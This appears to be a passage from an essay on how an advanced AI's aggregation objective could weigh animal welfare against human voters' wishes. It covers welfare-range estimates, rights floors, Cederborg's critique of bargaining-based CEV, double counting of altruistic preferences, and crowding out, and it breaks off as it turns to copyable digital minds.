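These figures already account for the probability that the animal is sentient, so a designer who multiplied them by that probability again would discount the animal twice. They compare how intense experiences can be at a given moment. They don't imply that one person is worth three chickens, because a human usually lives much longer than a chicken. Rethink Priorities gives an example in which a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a human's. If leaving a cage takes the chicken from half as badly off as she could be to a quarter as badly off, each year out of the cage is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 years of healthy human life.

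If one unit on the farm stands for the same fraction of a hen's welfare range as of a human's, the published figures can be used directly as weights. At the median estimate, the hens' gain adds about 266 units and B wins, while at the low estimate it adds less than 2 and A wins easily. A and B tie at a weight of 0.25, which is well inside the published range, so someone who accepted the whole method could still defend either kind of farm.

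A designer who wants the highest expected welfare should use the mean rather than the median. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical document, gives both for a slightly different set of models. For chickens, the mean (0.326) and the median (0.327) are nearly equal. For shrimp, the mean is 0.19 and the median is 0.029, so using the mean makes the weight more than six times as large.

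The estimates also assume hedonism, the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to how well a life goes. Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more. Chickens would still matter a good deal after a cut of that size, but their median weight would fall to about 0.11, and the hens on the farm would lose by 200 to 89.

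In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) argues that people trust the project's numbers too much. Scientists have hardly studied some species, and the main model treats a trait nobody has looked for as if it were absent. The model also records traits only as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as "social" although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. If each extra trait multiplied the welfare range instead of adding to it, the results would change enormously.

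Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with all of this in a reply to Brobin. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own, and pointed out that their errors don't all bias the results the same way. Better data on fish would probably raise their figures, while measuring traits by degree would lower some others. He relies more on a general argument that, if hedonism is true, animals probably don't feel things much more or less intensely than we do, and that anyone who claims a large difference has to justify it. A designer who started from the opposite presumption could read the same studies and choose a much lower weight. Fischer's best reply is that we should be no more confident in a low weight, or a weight of zero, than in a high one.

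### How a few kinds of being can take over the sum

At the median figure, about 32 shrimp have the same weight as one human, and people farm shrimp in very large numbers. The earlier calculation about ants assumed a 1% chance that they are sentient, but Duffy's mean estimate is 30%. At that estimate, with 2.5 million ants for every human, humans would outweigh ants only if ants' feelings were less than 1/750,000 as intense as ours.

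The problem gets worse with smaller creatures. According to the forum post *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, the project's assumptions imply that our effects on nematode worms matter much more than our effects on humans and farm animals, and our effects on microorganisms more still. Fischer, according to the post, apparently doesn't think the method applies to silkworms or anything simpler. This limit keeps the worms out of the sum, but then the most important decision is where to stop counting, which can't be derived from the weights.

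A single being could also dominate a weighted sum of welfare. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a "utility monster" that gains far more welfare from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. An AI that maximised the weighted sum would give the monster everything. A mind running on fast, cheap hardware might come close to being such a monster, though no animal does.

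Designers could reduce a utility monster's share of resources by making each extra unit of a group's welfare count for less than the one before. Suppose the monster gets 100 units of welfare from the same resources that give humanity one. If the AI adds the square roots of the two welfare totals instead of the totals, humanity keeps about 1% of the resources. If it adds their logarithms, each side gets half. The designers still have to decide what counts as a group, because if each ant species were one, ants would have thousands of shares and humans only one.

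Giving every being the same welfare range would remove a utility monster's advantage, but an ant's worst day would count as much as a human's. Rethink Priorities left a model like this out of its estimates because critics could accuse it of "stacking the deck in favor of animals".

### Floors as side constraints

Nozick answers the utility monster problem by arguing that people have rights that no amount of total welfare can override. He describes these rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Suppose a mob will kill five people unless the police punish an innocent man. If the police aim only to minimize rights violations, they should punish him. A side constraint forbids it, even though more people's rights will then be violated.

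Nozick considers a different rule for animals, which he sums up as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this rule, we could sacrifice an animal whenever the benefits to other animals or people outweighed its loss. We could not sacrifice a person in the same way, because Kantianism forbids treating people merely as means. A designer could implement the rule by giving animals weighted welfare terms and humans rights floors.

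A hen would then have no firm protection. If an experiment reduced one hen's welfare by 10 units and raised that of each of the other 199 hens by 0.1 units, the total would rise by 9.9, so the AI would carry it out. Nozick himself suspected that utilitarianism was incomplete even for animals. He tentatively connected people's side constraints with their ability to shape their lives according to an overall plan. That might explain why forcing a career on someone is wrong, but constant pain can harm a being that has no such plan.

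Nozick's constraints apply to what an agent does, whereas the floor defined earlier applies to how a being ends up. If the AI runs a farm, both forbid it from keeping hens in misery. If a farmer does so and the AI doesn't intervene, the AI breaks no side constraint, but it has still chosen an option that leaves the hens below the floor. A floor on outcomes therefore protects hens much more. But it would also apply to wild animals, many of which probably live below any reasonable minimum, so the AI would either have to remake wild nature or have no permitted options.

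Nussbaum's version gives each being several floors, one for each capability that a dignified life requires. In *Frontiers of Justice* she lists these capabilities, including health, freedom of movement, play and relationships, and adapts them to each species. Having more of one does not make up for falling short in another. If an AI could add a drug to the hens' feed that made life in a cage feel pleasant, their welfare might rise above zero on a hedonist's scale, and a single welfare floor would then allow intensive farming. The hens would still be unable to walk about or spread their wings, so on Nussbaum's view the cage would remain unjust.

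### When floors conflict, or nobody knows whether they apply

A floor rules out any option that breaches it, but it doesn't rank the options when all of them do. Suppose a disease reaches the farm and the AI has three treatments, none of which can keep every hen above zero. The first leaves one hen at −10, the second leaves two at −4, and the third leaves ten at −1. If the AI minimizes the number of hens below the floor, it will choose the first. The second has the smallest total shortfall, and the third is best for the worst-off hen. The designers need a second rule to decide which of these criteria matters most.

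Nussbaum treats such conflicts as tragic. In her view, when every choice leaves someone below a threshold, every choice does someone an injustice, and we should try to change the circumstances so that the conflict doesn't arise again. An AI could follow this advice by working on a vaccine, but it would still have to choose a treatment in the meantime.

Risk is another difficulty, because any barn might catch fire, and a floor that forbade every chance of serious harm would forbid keeping hens at all. Nozick faced the same problem with human rights and doubted that a theory of natural rights could specify how small a risk has to be before someone may impose it on others. A designer might allow each hen a 1% chance of falling below the floor. But with 200 hens facing independent risks, the chance that at least one falls below it is about 87%. If an AI exposed the same hen to a fresh 1% risk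 100 times, she would have a 63% chance of falling below the floor at least once, so the limit has to apply to her total risk over her lifetime.

Requiring only that a hen's expected welfare stay above zero would be too weak. Suppose a new kind of barn gave 90% of hens a welfare of +2 and the rest −10. Each hen's expected welfare would be +0.8, which meets the requirement, but one hen in ten would live in misery.

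Uncertainty about sentience is harder to handle with floors than with weights. A designer who becomes half as confident that salmon can feel can halve their weight, but a floor either protects salmon or doesn't. On Duffy's mean estimates, a cut-off at a 50% chance of sentience would protect pigs, cows, chickens and octopuses but leave out bees (47%) and salmon (45%). A 40% cut-off would protect both, but salmon's median estimate is only 33%, so a designer who used medians would still leave salmon out.

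These percentages are uncertain. Duffy starts from three researchers' earlier estimates and compares the traits an animal shows with those that humans can show without being conscious of it. Showing more traits raises an animal's estimate, and showing fewer lowers it. The size of the adjustment depends on an exponent that she describes as "somewhat arbitrary". A small change in the exponent would barely alter a weight, but it could make a species cross a cut-off and so gain or lose its whole floor.

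### The price of a floor

With a floor of zero, the AI chooses roomy farming whatever weight the hens have, and even if they have none.

Now suppose the farm has only 20 hens, but roomy farming still lowers the voters' welfare by 200 units, perhaps because most of the money goes on the building. The hens' total gain falls to 80. Even at full weight, with a unit of hen welfare counting as much as a unit of human welfare, the voters' loss outweighs the hens' gain. The floor still protects the hens as it did before.

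| Hens on the farm | Total gain in hen welfare | Loss to the voters | Weight at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 80 | 200 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 50 |

The last column shows the minimum weight the floor implies for a hen's welfare. With 20 hens, the AI acts as if each unit of their welfare were worth at least 2.5 units of a voter's. With one hen the figure is 50, and it would rise without limit as the barn became more expensive.

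A defender of welfare terms will find it absurd to value a hen's comfort 50 times as highly as a human's, especially when the same resources might help many more animals elsewhere. A defender of floors can reply that this ratio is not the reason for the floor. We could also calculate how much pleasure a crowd would have to get from a man's torture before a utilitarian would allow it, but nobody protects him because they find that figure acceptable. I find this reply convincing for severe suffering, but less so when a hen's welfare is only slightly below neutral and the voters would lose something important, such as medical care. Nozick leaves open whether even side constraints protecting people give way when respecting them would lead to catastrophe.

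Floors can also be too weak. If a hen's welfare is +0.1, a floor of zero gives the AI no reason to raise it to +4, even when doing so would take almost no resources. The AI could satisfy the floor by keeping no hens.

To set a weight, designers must know how a hen's feelings compare with a human's, which is the most uncertain number in the calculation. A floor requires only a judgment about whether the hen's life is bad for her, but that judgment depends on putting the zero point of welfare in the right place. If we have judged every hen's welfare 4 units too low, intensive farming really leaves her at +1 rather than −3, and the floor should not rule it out. The same error would not affect a welfare term, because the difference between the two farms would still be 4.

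### Cederborg's finding and his rule

The hens have so far been at risk from people who want cheap eggs and don't wish them harm. But some people do want others to suffer, and Thomas Cederborg found that the bargaining version of CEV rewards people for wanting this if the fallback is a random draw.

The reward grows with the harm the minority wants to inflict. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 to each ordinary voter, and 1% of voters want something different. If their wish is harmless and worth 0 to everyone else, the draw is worth 0.99, so the others would give up at most 0.01 to avoid it. If the 1% want to inflict a harm 10 times as bad as the best outcome is good, the draw is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, and the others would give up to 0.11. For a harm 50 times as bad, they would give up to 0.51. The minority is the same size in all three cases, and its members are not bluffing, since their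 delegates represent what they want.

Beings without votes could be harmed to punish or pressure voters who care about them. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. To avoid that, the heretics' delegates agree to a lesser punishment, in which the AI creates and tortures vast numbers of minds that each heretic cares about deeply. These minds had no part in the bargaining and suffer because the heretics care about them. On the farm, someone who sincerely wanted hens to suffer could exploit the ten hen lovers' concern in the same way.

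The flaw went unnoticed for years, although CEV was well known. Cederborg and Chi (2024), in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis*, suggest that this was partly because Bostrom designed the parliament for one person's moral theories, which rarely require hurting other theories, whereas some people among billions will want to hurt others.

Obvious fixes create new problems. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg considers allowing delegates to propose only changes that make nobody worse off. With billions of people, every action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on. Removing the random draw would let a united 51% do whatever it liked to the other 49%, even if the majority hardly cared about the result.

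A weighted sum can give too much influence to someone with very narrow wishes if the AI first rescales everyone's wishes to have the same variance, which is meant to give each voter equal influence. Suppose there are a million options. An ordinary voter likes half of them and dislikes the rest, while Bob wants only one and hates all the others equally. After rescaling, the gap between good and bad is 2 for the ordinary voter and about 1,000 for Bob, so he can outvote nearly 500 people who oppose him. A superintelligence would have far more than a million options, and with enough of them Bob could outvote billions.

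Under Cederborg's remedy, a preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, counts only if it is a form of concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve fails both tests, so their delegates can no longer use it in the bargaining. The rule protects every member of the extrapolation base in the same way.

Cederborg's rule, as stated, doesn't cover hens because they are outside the base. A designer could extend it to them, but a hen can't approve of anything in the relevant sense. The AI could extrapolate her approval, which would be as difficult as extrapolating a squirrel's, or a proxy could approve for her but might do it badly. The simplest solution is to drop the approval requirement for beings that can't give it and count only preferences that show concern for them. The AI would then ignore the wish to see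 hens suffer, and the ten hen lovers would keep their influence.

Much therefore depends on what counts as "concern". A farmer may want hens kept in small cages because he sincerely believes they feel safest there, but acting on his concern would harm them. It would be safer to ask whether granting a wish would improve the hen's life, using the same evidence as a welfare term. Humans face a milder form of this problem. In another of Cederborg's examples, everyone wants the AI to change Dave so that he no longer likes cracking his knuckles, and Dave objects. Cederborg thinks a safe AI would leave Dave alone. But if the others were worried about his joints, their wish would seem to count as concern, and Cederborg's rule would allow it. Requiring Dave's approval in every case would protect him. The same requirement would be very bad for hens, because they cannot give approval and so even the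 kindest wishes about them would no longer count.

Even a perfect version of the rule would not get the hens out of intensive farming. The ninety voters' wish for cheap eggs is a preference about their own breakfast, so the rule would not affect it. Preventing harm from indifference would still require a welfare term or a rights floor.

### Using both

Cederborg gives a reason not to rely on floors alone. He argues that a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve will find ways around the limits on its behaviour, so what the AI wants for him matters most. An AI with a floor for hens and no welfare term wouldn't want to hurt them, but it would have no reason to help them beyond the minimum. If it could save money by harming the hens without lowering their measured welfare, its objective would give it no reason not to. A welfare term gives the AI a reason to find out how the hens are really doing.

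The floor and the weight also work together in ordinary decisions. Suppose a third option, an even better barn (C), takes another 0.3 units from each of the 100 voters and raises each of the 200 hens from +1 to +3. With only a floor of zero, the AI chooses B, because C is worse for the voters and both barns keep the hens above the floor. With the floor and a weight of 0.2, it chooses C, since the hens' extra 400 units add 80 to the score and the voters lose 30. The floor also limits the harm from setting the weight too low. Hens could be left in misery if there were no floor, but with one they would miss only some improvements above the minimum.

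Floors can also protect voters from welfare terms. If insects' welfare dominated the sum, or a utility monster appeared, floors for humans would stop the AI from taking people's food, homes and safety. Everything above those floors could still go to the insects, so the floors would need to be high enough for a good life, not just survival.

A softer design replaces the floor with a heavier weight for suffering below it. Suppose each unit of a hen's welfare counts 4 below zero and 0.2 above it. Moving a hen from −3 to +1 then adds 3 × 4 + 1 × 0.2 = 12.2 to the score, and roomy farming wins only if there are at least 17 hens. This design limits how much others can lose for one individual's sake, can give less weight to beings that are unlikely to be sentient, and can still compare options that all leave somebody below the line. However, it no longer guarantees each individual the protection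 of the floor. A single hen would stay in intensive farming, and a large enough number of ants could again outweigh everyone else.

I would use a hard floor for severe suffering in animals that are very likely to be sentient, such as hens and pigs, and weights for everything else. The floor would protect hens from severe suffering even if their welfare were weighted too low, while harm to insects wouldn't automatically rule out ploughing a field. Designers would still need a rule for when floors conflict, and minimising the total shortfall seems a reasonable place to start.

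### Who chooses the numbers

If the voters choose the weights and floors, hens again depend on voters' goodwill. Designers could set both before the AI starts, but designers eat eggs too, so they share the voters' interest in a low weight for hens, and they could cite respectable research for one below 0.25.

Setting weights and floors is partly a scientific task. Evidence about pain in hens could reasonably change the estimate of their welfare range, and designers could let the AI update the weight by a fixed method as the evidence improves. But whether equal suffering counts equally in every species, and how high to set a rights floor, are moral questions that further study of hens won't settle. Designers could have scientists estimate what animals feel and let a body chosen by a wider group of people decide how much those feelings should count. Its members could choose the rules before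 learning how the rules would affect them personally. They would still all be human, and it would remain unresolved whether later voters should be able to change their decisions.

Leaving the numbers out is also a choice. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes an argument by Tse and colleagues that current AI alignment methods, including training on human ratings and on written principles, don't account for animals at all. In the formula, this gives animals a weight of zero and no floor. *Positive Alignment* recommends explicitly weighing human prosperity against animals' flourishing, which would at least let others see the weight and argue about it.

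## Counting the same welfare twice

When a designer adds a welfare term for hens, some voters usually care about hens already. On the farm with 100 voters and 200 hens, ten voters do. Roomy farming (B) must gain more than 200 units to outweigh the voters' losses. The ten voters' concern adds 80 units and a welfare term with a weight of 0.2 adds 160, so neither is enough alone. If the AI counts both, B gets 240 units and wins by 40.

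To see what happened, split each voter's wish into her own interests, v, and her concern for the hens. If voter i values a unit of hen j's welfare at aᵢⱼ, then

uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) + aᵢ₁h₁(x) + … + aᵢₘhₘ(x)

Putting this into the AI's score and collecting everything that multiplies hⱼ gives the total weight on hen j:

Kⱼ = kⱼ + w₁a₁ⱼ + … + wₙaₙⱼ

So the hen gets the weight of the term plus the sum of the voters' concern for her. On the farm that is 0.2 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.3, and B wins whenever her total weight is above 0.25.

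The concern part grows with the number of people who care. If 1,000 voters valued hens as the ten do, their concern alone would give each hen a weight of 10. A unit of her welfare would then count as much as ten units of a voter's own interests, even though her capacity to suffer would not have changed.

### Why the extra weight looks like an error

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that counting external preferences, those about other people's lives, is a form of double counting. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preference, a swimmer's interest in the pool counts once through the swimmer and again through the admirer, while the interest of a theatregoer with no admirers counts only once.

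Dworkin argues that adding up preferences appeals to us because it seems to treat everyone as an equal, but that external preferences undermine this equality. Hostile ones reduce the weight a person gets instead of adding to it. If racists want scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than to a Black patient who needs it more, counting their preference makes the Black patient's health matter less.

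The economist John Harsanyi, a preference utilitarian, at first excluded only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought that people who wish others ill still belong to the moral community, but that their hostile preferences should not count. He later excluded kind external preferences as well, because people with many well-wishers would otherwise count for more than people with few.

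The same unfairness could arise among animals. Two hens might suffer equally, one near a town full of people who care about hens and the other near a town where nobody does. If both hens have a term of 0.2, the townspeople's concern could raise the first hen's weight to 0.3 and leave the second's at 0.2. Rats would presumably get less weight than either hen.

### Why it might not be an error

Each of the ten hen lovers favours B, because her concern for the hens outweighs the 2 units she loses through the price of eggs. If the AI excludes external preferences, it ignores that concern and counts only her loss, so it records her as a supporter of intensive farming.

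She can fairly object that this takes away part of her vote. How hens live may matter more to her than anything she eats, and it is her own value, which she may have thought about for years. A voter who cares only about himself would lose nothing under this rule. The rule also draws a strange distinction between ideals. It would still count a wish to keep a river undammed, because that isn't about how anyone's life goes, but not a wish to keep hens out of cages.

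Some of her concern may also be part of her own welfare. If the sight of caged hens upsets her, she and the hens both suffer, and counting both doesn't count the same welfare twice. We count a mother's grief in addition to her child's illness. But her wish that hens live well may extend far beyond anything she feels, even to farms she will never hear about, and that part of her concern is harder to describe as her own welfare.

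It also matters whether she is expressing a desire or a judgment. Suppose she thinks a fair decision would count a unit of hen welfare as 0.2 of a unit of human welfare. The welfare term already gives hens that weight, and adding her concern raises it to 0.3, which is more than she thinks is fair. If instead she wants hens to do well in the way that another voter wants an opera house, the welfare term satisfies the hens' claim, and she still has a claim of her own. Extrapolation might reveal which she means, though many people probably mean some of each.

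### Alice and Bob's apartment

Economists met a similar problem in cost-benefit analysis, which compares what people would pay for a project with what it costs. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who live together on separate budgets. They could rent a larger apartment with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and $50 more for the other person to have theirs. The extra rent is $250 a month.

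Their private values come to $200, which is less than the $250 rent. Adding the altruistic values brings the total to $300 and makes the apartment look worth the money, but that total includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge and leaves out her regret at his rent. If they take the apartment and split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Each loses $25 privately and, caring half as much about the other's loss as about their own, feels $12.50 worse on the other's behalf, so both would have been better off staying where they were.

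This works because their altruism is pure. A pure altruist cares about another person's well-being as that person sees it, so Alice weighs Bob's rent against his lounge exactly as he does. A paternalistic altruist cares about some part of another person's life regardless of what that person would choose. For example, Alice might want Bob to have a safer car even if he would rather keep the money.

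For pure altruists, Bergstrom proves that if the private values add up to more than the cost, the cost can be shared so that at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. The converse fails, because someone may accept a private loss for the sake of a person she loves. He also shows that private values correctly indicate whether to provide more or less of any one public good, provided that no simple transfer of money could already benefit everyone and that some technical conditions hold. Flores (2002) warns in *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics* that the earlier results don't extend to changes in public goods in general, and that a test based on selfish benefits can reject good projects.

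Bergstrom reports that other economists disagreed about how broadly to apply this result. Paul Milgrom held that analysts should add up only private valuations, which several environmental economists found hard to accept. Michael Hanemann replied that valuing something out of altruism is as legitimate as valuing it for any other reason. Michael Jones-Lee extended the result to one kind of paternalism, but found that when people care specifically about others' safety, the right value lies between the private value and the full altruistic value.

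The amounts at stake can be large. In a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. The payments were hypothetical, and Bergstrom allows that people may have overstated their generosity.

### From Bob to a hen

Alice's mistake was to forget Bob's rent. The hens have no such cost, so the ten voters' 80 units leave out no cost to the hens, though they could leave out costs to other people. Suppose the ten cared about a unit of any other voter's welfare as much as a unit of a hen's, at 0.01. B takes 2 units from each of the 99 others, so each of the ten would subtract 1.98 units from their support for B, or about 20 units for all ten. Their support would fall from 80 to about 60. With the welfare term, B would still win, by about 20 instead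 of 40.

A larger difference is that Bob's welfare was in the sum from the start. If an analyst ignores Alice's $50, Bob's own $100 still counts. If the designers ignore voters' concern for a hen who has no welfare term, her welfare isn't counted at all. Carlier and Treich (2020), in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics*, imagine superior aliens who take over the Earth, farm humans for meat and care about them to some extent. If alien economists dismissed that concern as double counting and never counted the humans directly, they would leave human welfare out entirely. Bergstrom's result can therefore be used against counting concern for hens only if the hens' own welfare is already in the sum.

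The result also relies on people being able to share a project's costs so that everyone gains. On the farm, the ten hen lovers gain too little to compensate the other 90 voters for their loss, and the hens, who gain the most, have nothing to pay with. B can still win under a weighted sum, which doesn't require anyone to compensate the losers. Bergstrom's theorem is about whether everyone can gain, so it can't be used to decide whether 240 or 160 is the right figure for B.

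Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal Welfare Economics*, work through a similar case based on the 2008 California ballot initiative against battery cages. In their invented figures, the ban costs people $75 million. Hens gain $100 million a year, and Californians gain 25 cents for every dollar the hens gain, or $25 million. People therefore have a net loss of $50 million, but counting the hens' gain directly raises total benefits to $125 million, which exceeds the cost.

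Here the double count doesn't change the result, because the hens' $100 million already exceeds the cost. If the hens gained only $70 million, their benefit alone would not cover the cost, but the altruistic gain would raise the total to $87.5 million and the ban would pass. With these figures, double counting changes the result whenever the hens' gain is between $60 million and $75 million. The farm falls in the equivalent range.

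People's concern for animals is often mixed with other motives. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, note that human altruism may match the animals' own preferences more or less closely. A voter might want hens kept outdoors because it looks natural, even in a place where foxes terrify them. Adding her preference to a term for the hens' welfare wouldn't count the same welfare twice, because that term would weigh against what she wants.

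Carlier and Treich add that people asked about wildlife may value saving ten birds as much as saving 1,000, and that familiarity with a species may bias their answers. Extrapolation should remove simple mistakes about numbers, but it might not remove a settled preference for free-range farming.

Motives vary even among people who give money for wildlife. Bergstrom reports that when Stevens and colleagues went back to people they had surveyed about restoring animal populations, about 40% said they wanted to do their fair share. Others liked knowing that the animals would continue to exist, or having contributed to a good cause. None of these motives is quite the same as wanting an individual animal to have a good life, so a designer shouldn't assume that all of a voter's concern duplicates a welfare term.

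### What economists of animal welfare say

Economists disagree about whether to count animals' welfare directly. Lusk and Norwood quote John McInerney, who treated farm animals as resources and wrote that effects on them are "only relevant if they are experienced by people." On his view, animals' welfare can't be counted twice, because it counts only through people's concern for it. Carlier and Treich argue for counting it directly, at least sometimes, because animals can feel pleasure and pain and economics otherwise judges policies by their effects on welfare.

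The public seems to agree with Carlier and Treich. Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Animal Welfare and Social Decisions*, surveyed a representative sample in Sweden and found that a clear majority wanted animal welfare to count in its own right in public decisions. Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, repeated his question with 1,526 people in France, and 93% wanted animal suffering to count directly. The most common answer in both countries was that animal suffering should count as much as an equal amount of human suffering. More than a fifth of the French sample wanted it to count for more, which Espinosa and Treich find implausible.

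They then asked respondents whether a society that gives an animal's suffering direct weight should also consider the people who are unhappy about that suffering. The question included an argument for counting both, that two beings suffer, and an argument against, that this would be "like counting the animal's suffering twice." Of the respondents, 82.8% wanted to count both.

This is decent evidence about what people find fair, but the wording favoured one answer. The example was a dog in pain and an owner unhappy about it, so there really were two sufferers. Nobody asked about a voter who wants hens to live well on farms she will never see or think about.

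The respondents' other answers also fit badly with counting both animals' welfare and people's concern for it. Asked about equal suffering in a cow and a chicken, 88.2% said that society should give them equal weight. But Espinosa and Treich cite studies in which people would pay more to improve cows' lives than chickens'. If an AI gave cows and chickens equal welfare terms and then added people's concern, the cow would get more weight. Unless people come to care about the two animals equally, the AI can't both add people's concern and weigh the animals equally, though most respondents asked for both.

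Espinosa and Treich recognise this difficulty. They see no reason to leave out altruistic feelings if society cares about all the welfare that people and animals experience. But they find it unclear why animals that humans happen to love should deserve better protection, especially when helping one species costs another. They also point out that one standard worry about altruism is weaker here. Humans care about each other's welfare, which produces complicated effects, but animals, except perhaps some pets, don't usually care how humans are doing.

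### Four remedies, and voters who wish hens harm

If a designer decides that the extra weight is an error, the AI could remove it in at least four ways. It could ignore external preferences and keep the welfare term. It could drop the term and rely on the voters' concern. It could keep both but subtract the part of the concern that duplicates the term. Or it could use the larger of the weights that the two routes give the hen.

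The choice matters more when some voters are hostile. Suppose 15 of the 90 other voters dislike hens so much that each values a unit of hen welfare at −0.02. Together they contribute −0.3, while the ten hen lovers contribute +0.1. Suppose also that a quarter of the hen lovers' concern is their own distress at seeing caged hens, and that the rest duplicates the term for hen welfare.

| Method | Weight on a hen, ten hen lovers only | Units added for B (it needs more than 200) | Weight on a hen, with 15 hostile voters too |
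|---|---|---|---|
| Count both | 0.3 | 240 | 0 |
| Ignore external preferences | 0.2 | 160 | 0.2 |
| Drop the welfare term | 0.1 | 80 | −0.2 |
| Subtract the overlap | 0.225 | 180 | −0.075 |
| Use the larger weight | 0.2 | 160 | 0.2 |

All four remedies return the hens to intensive farming. With a negative weight, the AI would choose the worse barn even if both barns cost the same, because it would treat the hens' suffering as a benefit.

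Dropping the welfare term removes the double count, but it is the worst option for hens because their treatment would then depend only on the balance of love and hatred for them among voters.

Ignoring external preferences protects hens from hatred completely, as long as hens have a term in the aggregation, but it does nothing for a being the designers overlooked. If the designers gave shrimp a weight of zero and a million voters came to care about shrimp, the AI would have to ignore that concern.

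Subtracting the overlap is the most accurate method in theory, because it keeps the part of the voter's concern that is her own, but it is also the hardest to carry out. With these figures, B would win only if more than half of the hen lovers' concern were separate from the hens' welfare, and that seems difficult to check. Subtraction also doesn't remove hostility, since a wish to see hens suffer duplicates nothing in the term. If the AI counts the hen lovers' distress as part of their welfare, it also needs a reason not to count the misery of people who hate seeing hens content. Harsanyi's reason was the hostility itself, and he excluded hostile preferences whether or not they counted anything twice.

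Using the larger weight has the same effect as adding a term that raises the voters' concern to 0.2 and does nothing once their concern exceeds that. Voters can therefore raise the hens' protection but can't lower it below the minimum. If 26 voters cared as the ten do, and nobody was hostile, their concern would come to 0.26 and B would win. The drawback is that the first 20 voters who care about hens would have no effect. They could object that the AI ignored their views, though they could hardly complain that it ignored hens.

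Hostile voters could still reduce the hen's weight under this method by cancelling out kind ones. With 30 hen lovers and the 15 hostile voters, concern would fall from 0.3 to zero and the hen's weight from 0.3 to 0.2. Designers could prevent this by extending Cederborg's rule to hens, which would filter out the hostile wishes.

A filter of this kind is also less drastic than removing hostile people from the base. Baum considers whether to deny standing to "antisocial psychopaths", as some democracies deny convicted felons the vote, and warns that ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed greatly over time. With a filter, someone who hates hens would keep his vote on other subjects, such as roads and schools. The designers would still have to decide which wishes count as hostile, but if they made a mistake, he would lose his say on only one subject.

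Using the larger weight and filtering out hostility looks like the best of these designs if 0.2 is the designers' estimate of what a hen's welfare should count for. It gives hen lovers room to persuade others, and it doesn't disadvantage hens that nobody loves. But if the designers chose 0.2 as a cautious minimum and expected voters to add to it, counting both may be closer to what they intended. They need to decide which they mean before they choose the number.

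A rights floor avoids the problem because it isn't part of the sum. If it rules out intensive farming, the number of voters who approve makes no difference. Voters' concern still counts in choosing among the remaining barns.

### When hen lovers spend their influence elsewhere

So far we have assumed that the voters' concern stays the same whether or not hens have a welfare term. That holds in a plain weighted sum, since a voter's wish doesn't get weaker when the AI has another reason to grant it. But a bargaining parliament may produce what economists call crowding out, where a delegate who knows about the term decides that the hens need less help and saves its limited influence for something else.

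Suppose a unit of influence moves the score by one unit, and each of the ten delegates would spend 8 units on hens without the term. If the term is added and the delegates don't change their spending, B gets 160 from the term and 80 from the delegates, for a total of 240. If each delegate cuts its spending to 3, B gets 190 and loses, and the term has raised B's score by only 110 units instead of 160.

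Well-informed delegates would see that B needs just over 40 units from them and try to provide them, but each would prefer the others to contribute. *Animal welfare as a public good* (Espinosa and Treich, 2024) describes the same problem among shoppers. When one person pays more for better treatment, everyone who cares about animals benefits, so at the market equilibrium the animals' quality of life is too low. The ten delegates could agree to contribute 4.1 units each, and a parliament gives them a chance to negotiate such a deal, which shoppers rarely have.

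A token welfare term could be worse than none. At a weight of 0.02, it adds only 16 units of support for the hens. If it reassured the ten delegates enough that each cut its spending by 2, the hens would lose 20 units and end up with less support than they had without the term.

The amount of crowding out depends on why people care. Someone who cares only about how the hens live has no reason to keep spending once the hens are safe. Someone who likes to contribute personally, as some of Stevens's respondents did, would have less reason to stop. Extrapolation might make crowding out more common if people who understood themselves better cared more about results and less about feeling generous, but nobody knows whether they would.

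Crowding out can be a good result, and the animal lover in Yudkowsky's example hoped for it from built-in protection. If the built-in term is large enough to decide the outcome by itself, any extra influence she used on hens would be wasted, and she is right to use it elsewhere. The danger is that delegates will think the term is large enough when it isn't.

Designers could prevent crowding out by hiding the hens' term from the delegates while they bargain and having the AI add it afterwards. Yudkowsky's check on CEV uses a similar device, removing any thought of the check from the people the AI models. Hiding the term would give B its full 240, but it brings back the double count, and the hen lovers would sometimes give up influence over schools or hospitals to get a protection that the hens already had. Topping up has the opposite fault. If delegates know that the AI will raise the hens'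 weight to 0.2 whatever they do, they gain nothing by using a little influence on hens, and will use it only if together they can push the weight above 0.2.

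## Digital minds that can be copied

A digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on computer hardware and could be a moral patient, differs from a hen in ways that matter for voting. Unlike a hen, it might be able to object to the weight that designers give its welfare and dismiss a proxy who votes badly for it. It could read the aggregation formula, find its own weight and argue against it better than most voters could. This removes many of the reasons for giving a being protection instead of a vote. But giving it a vote could let anyone with enough hardware gain votes by making thousands of copies of it, a problem that doesn't arise in practice with hens.

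### Minds that can speak for themselves

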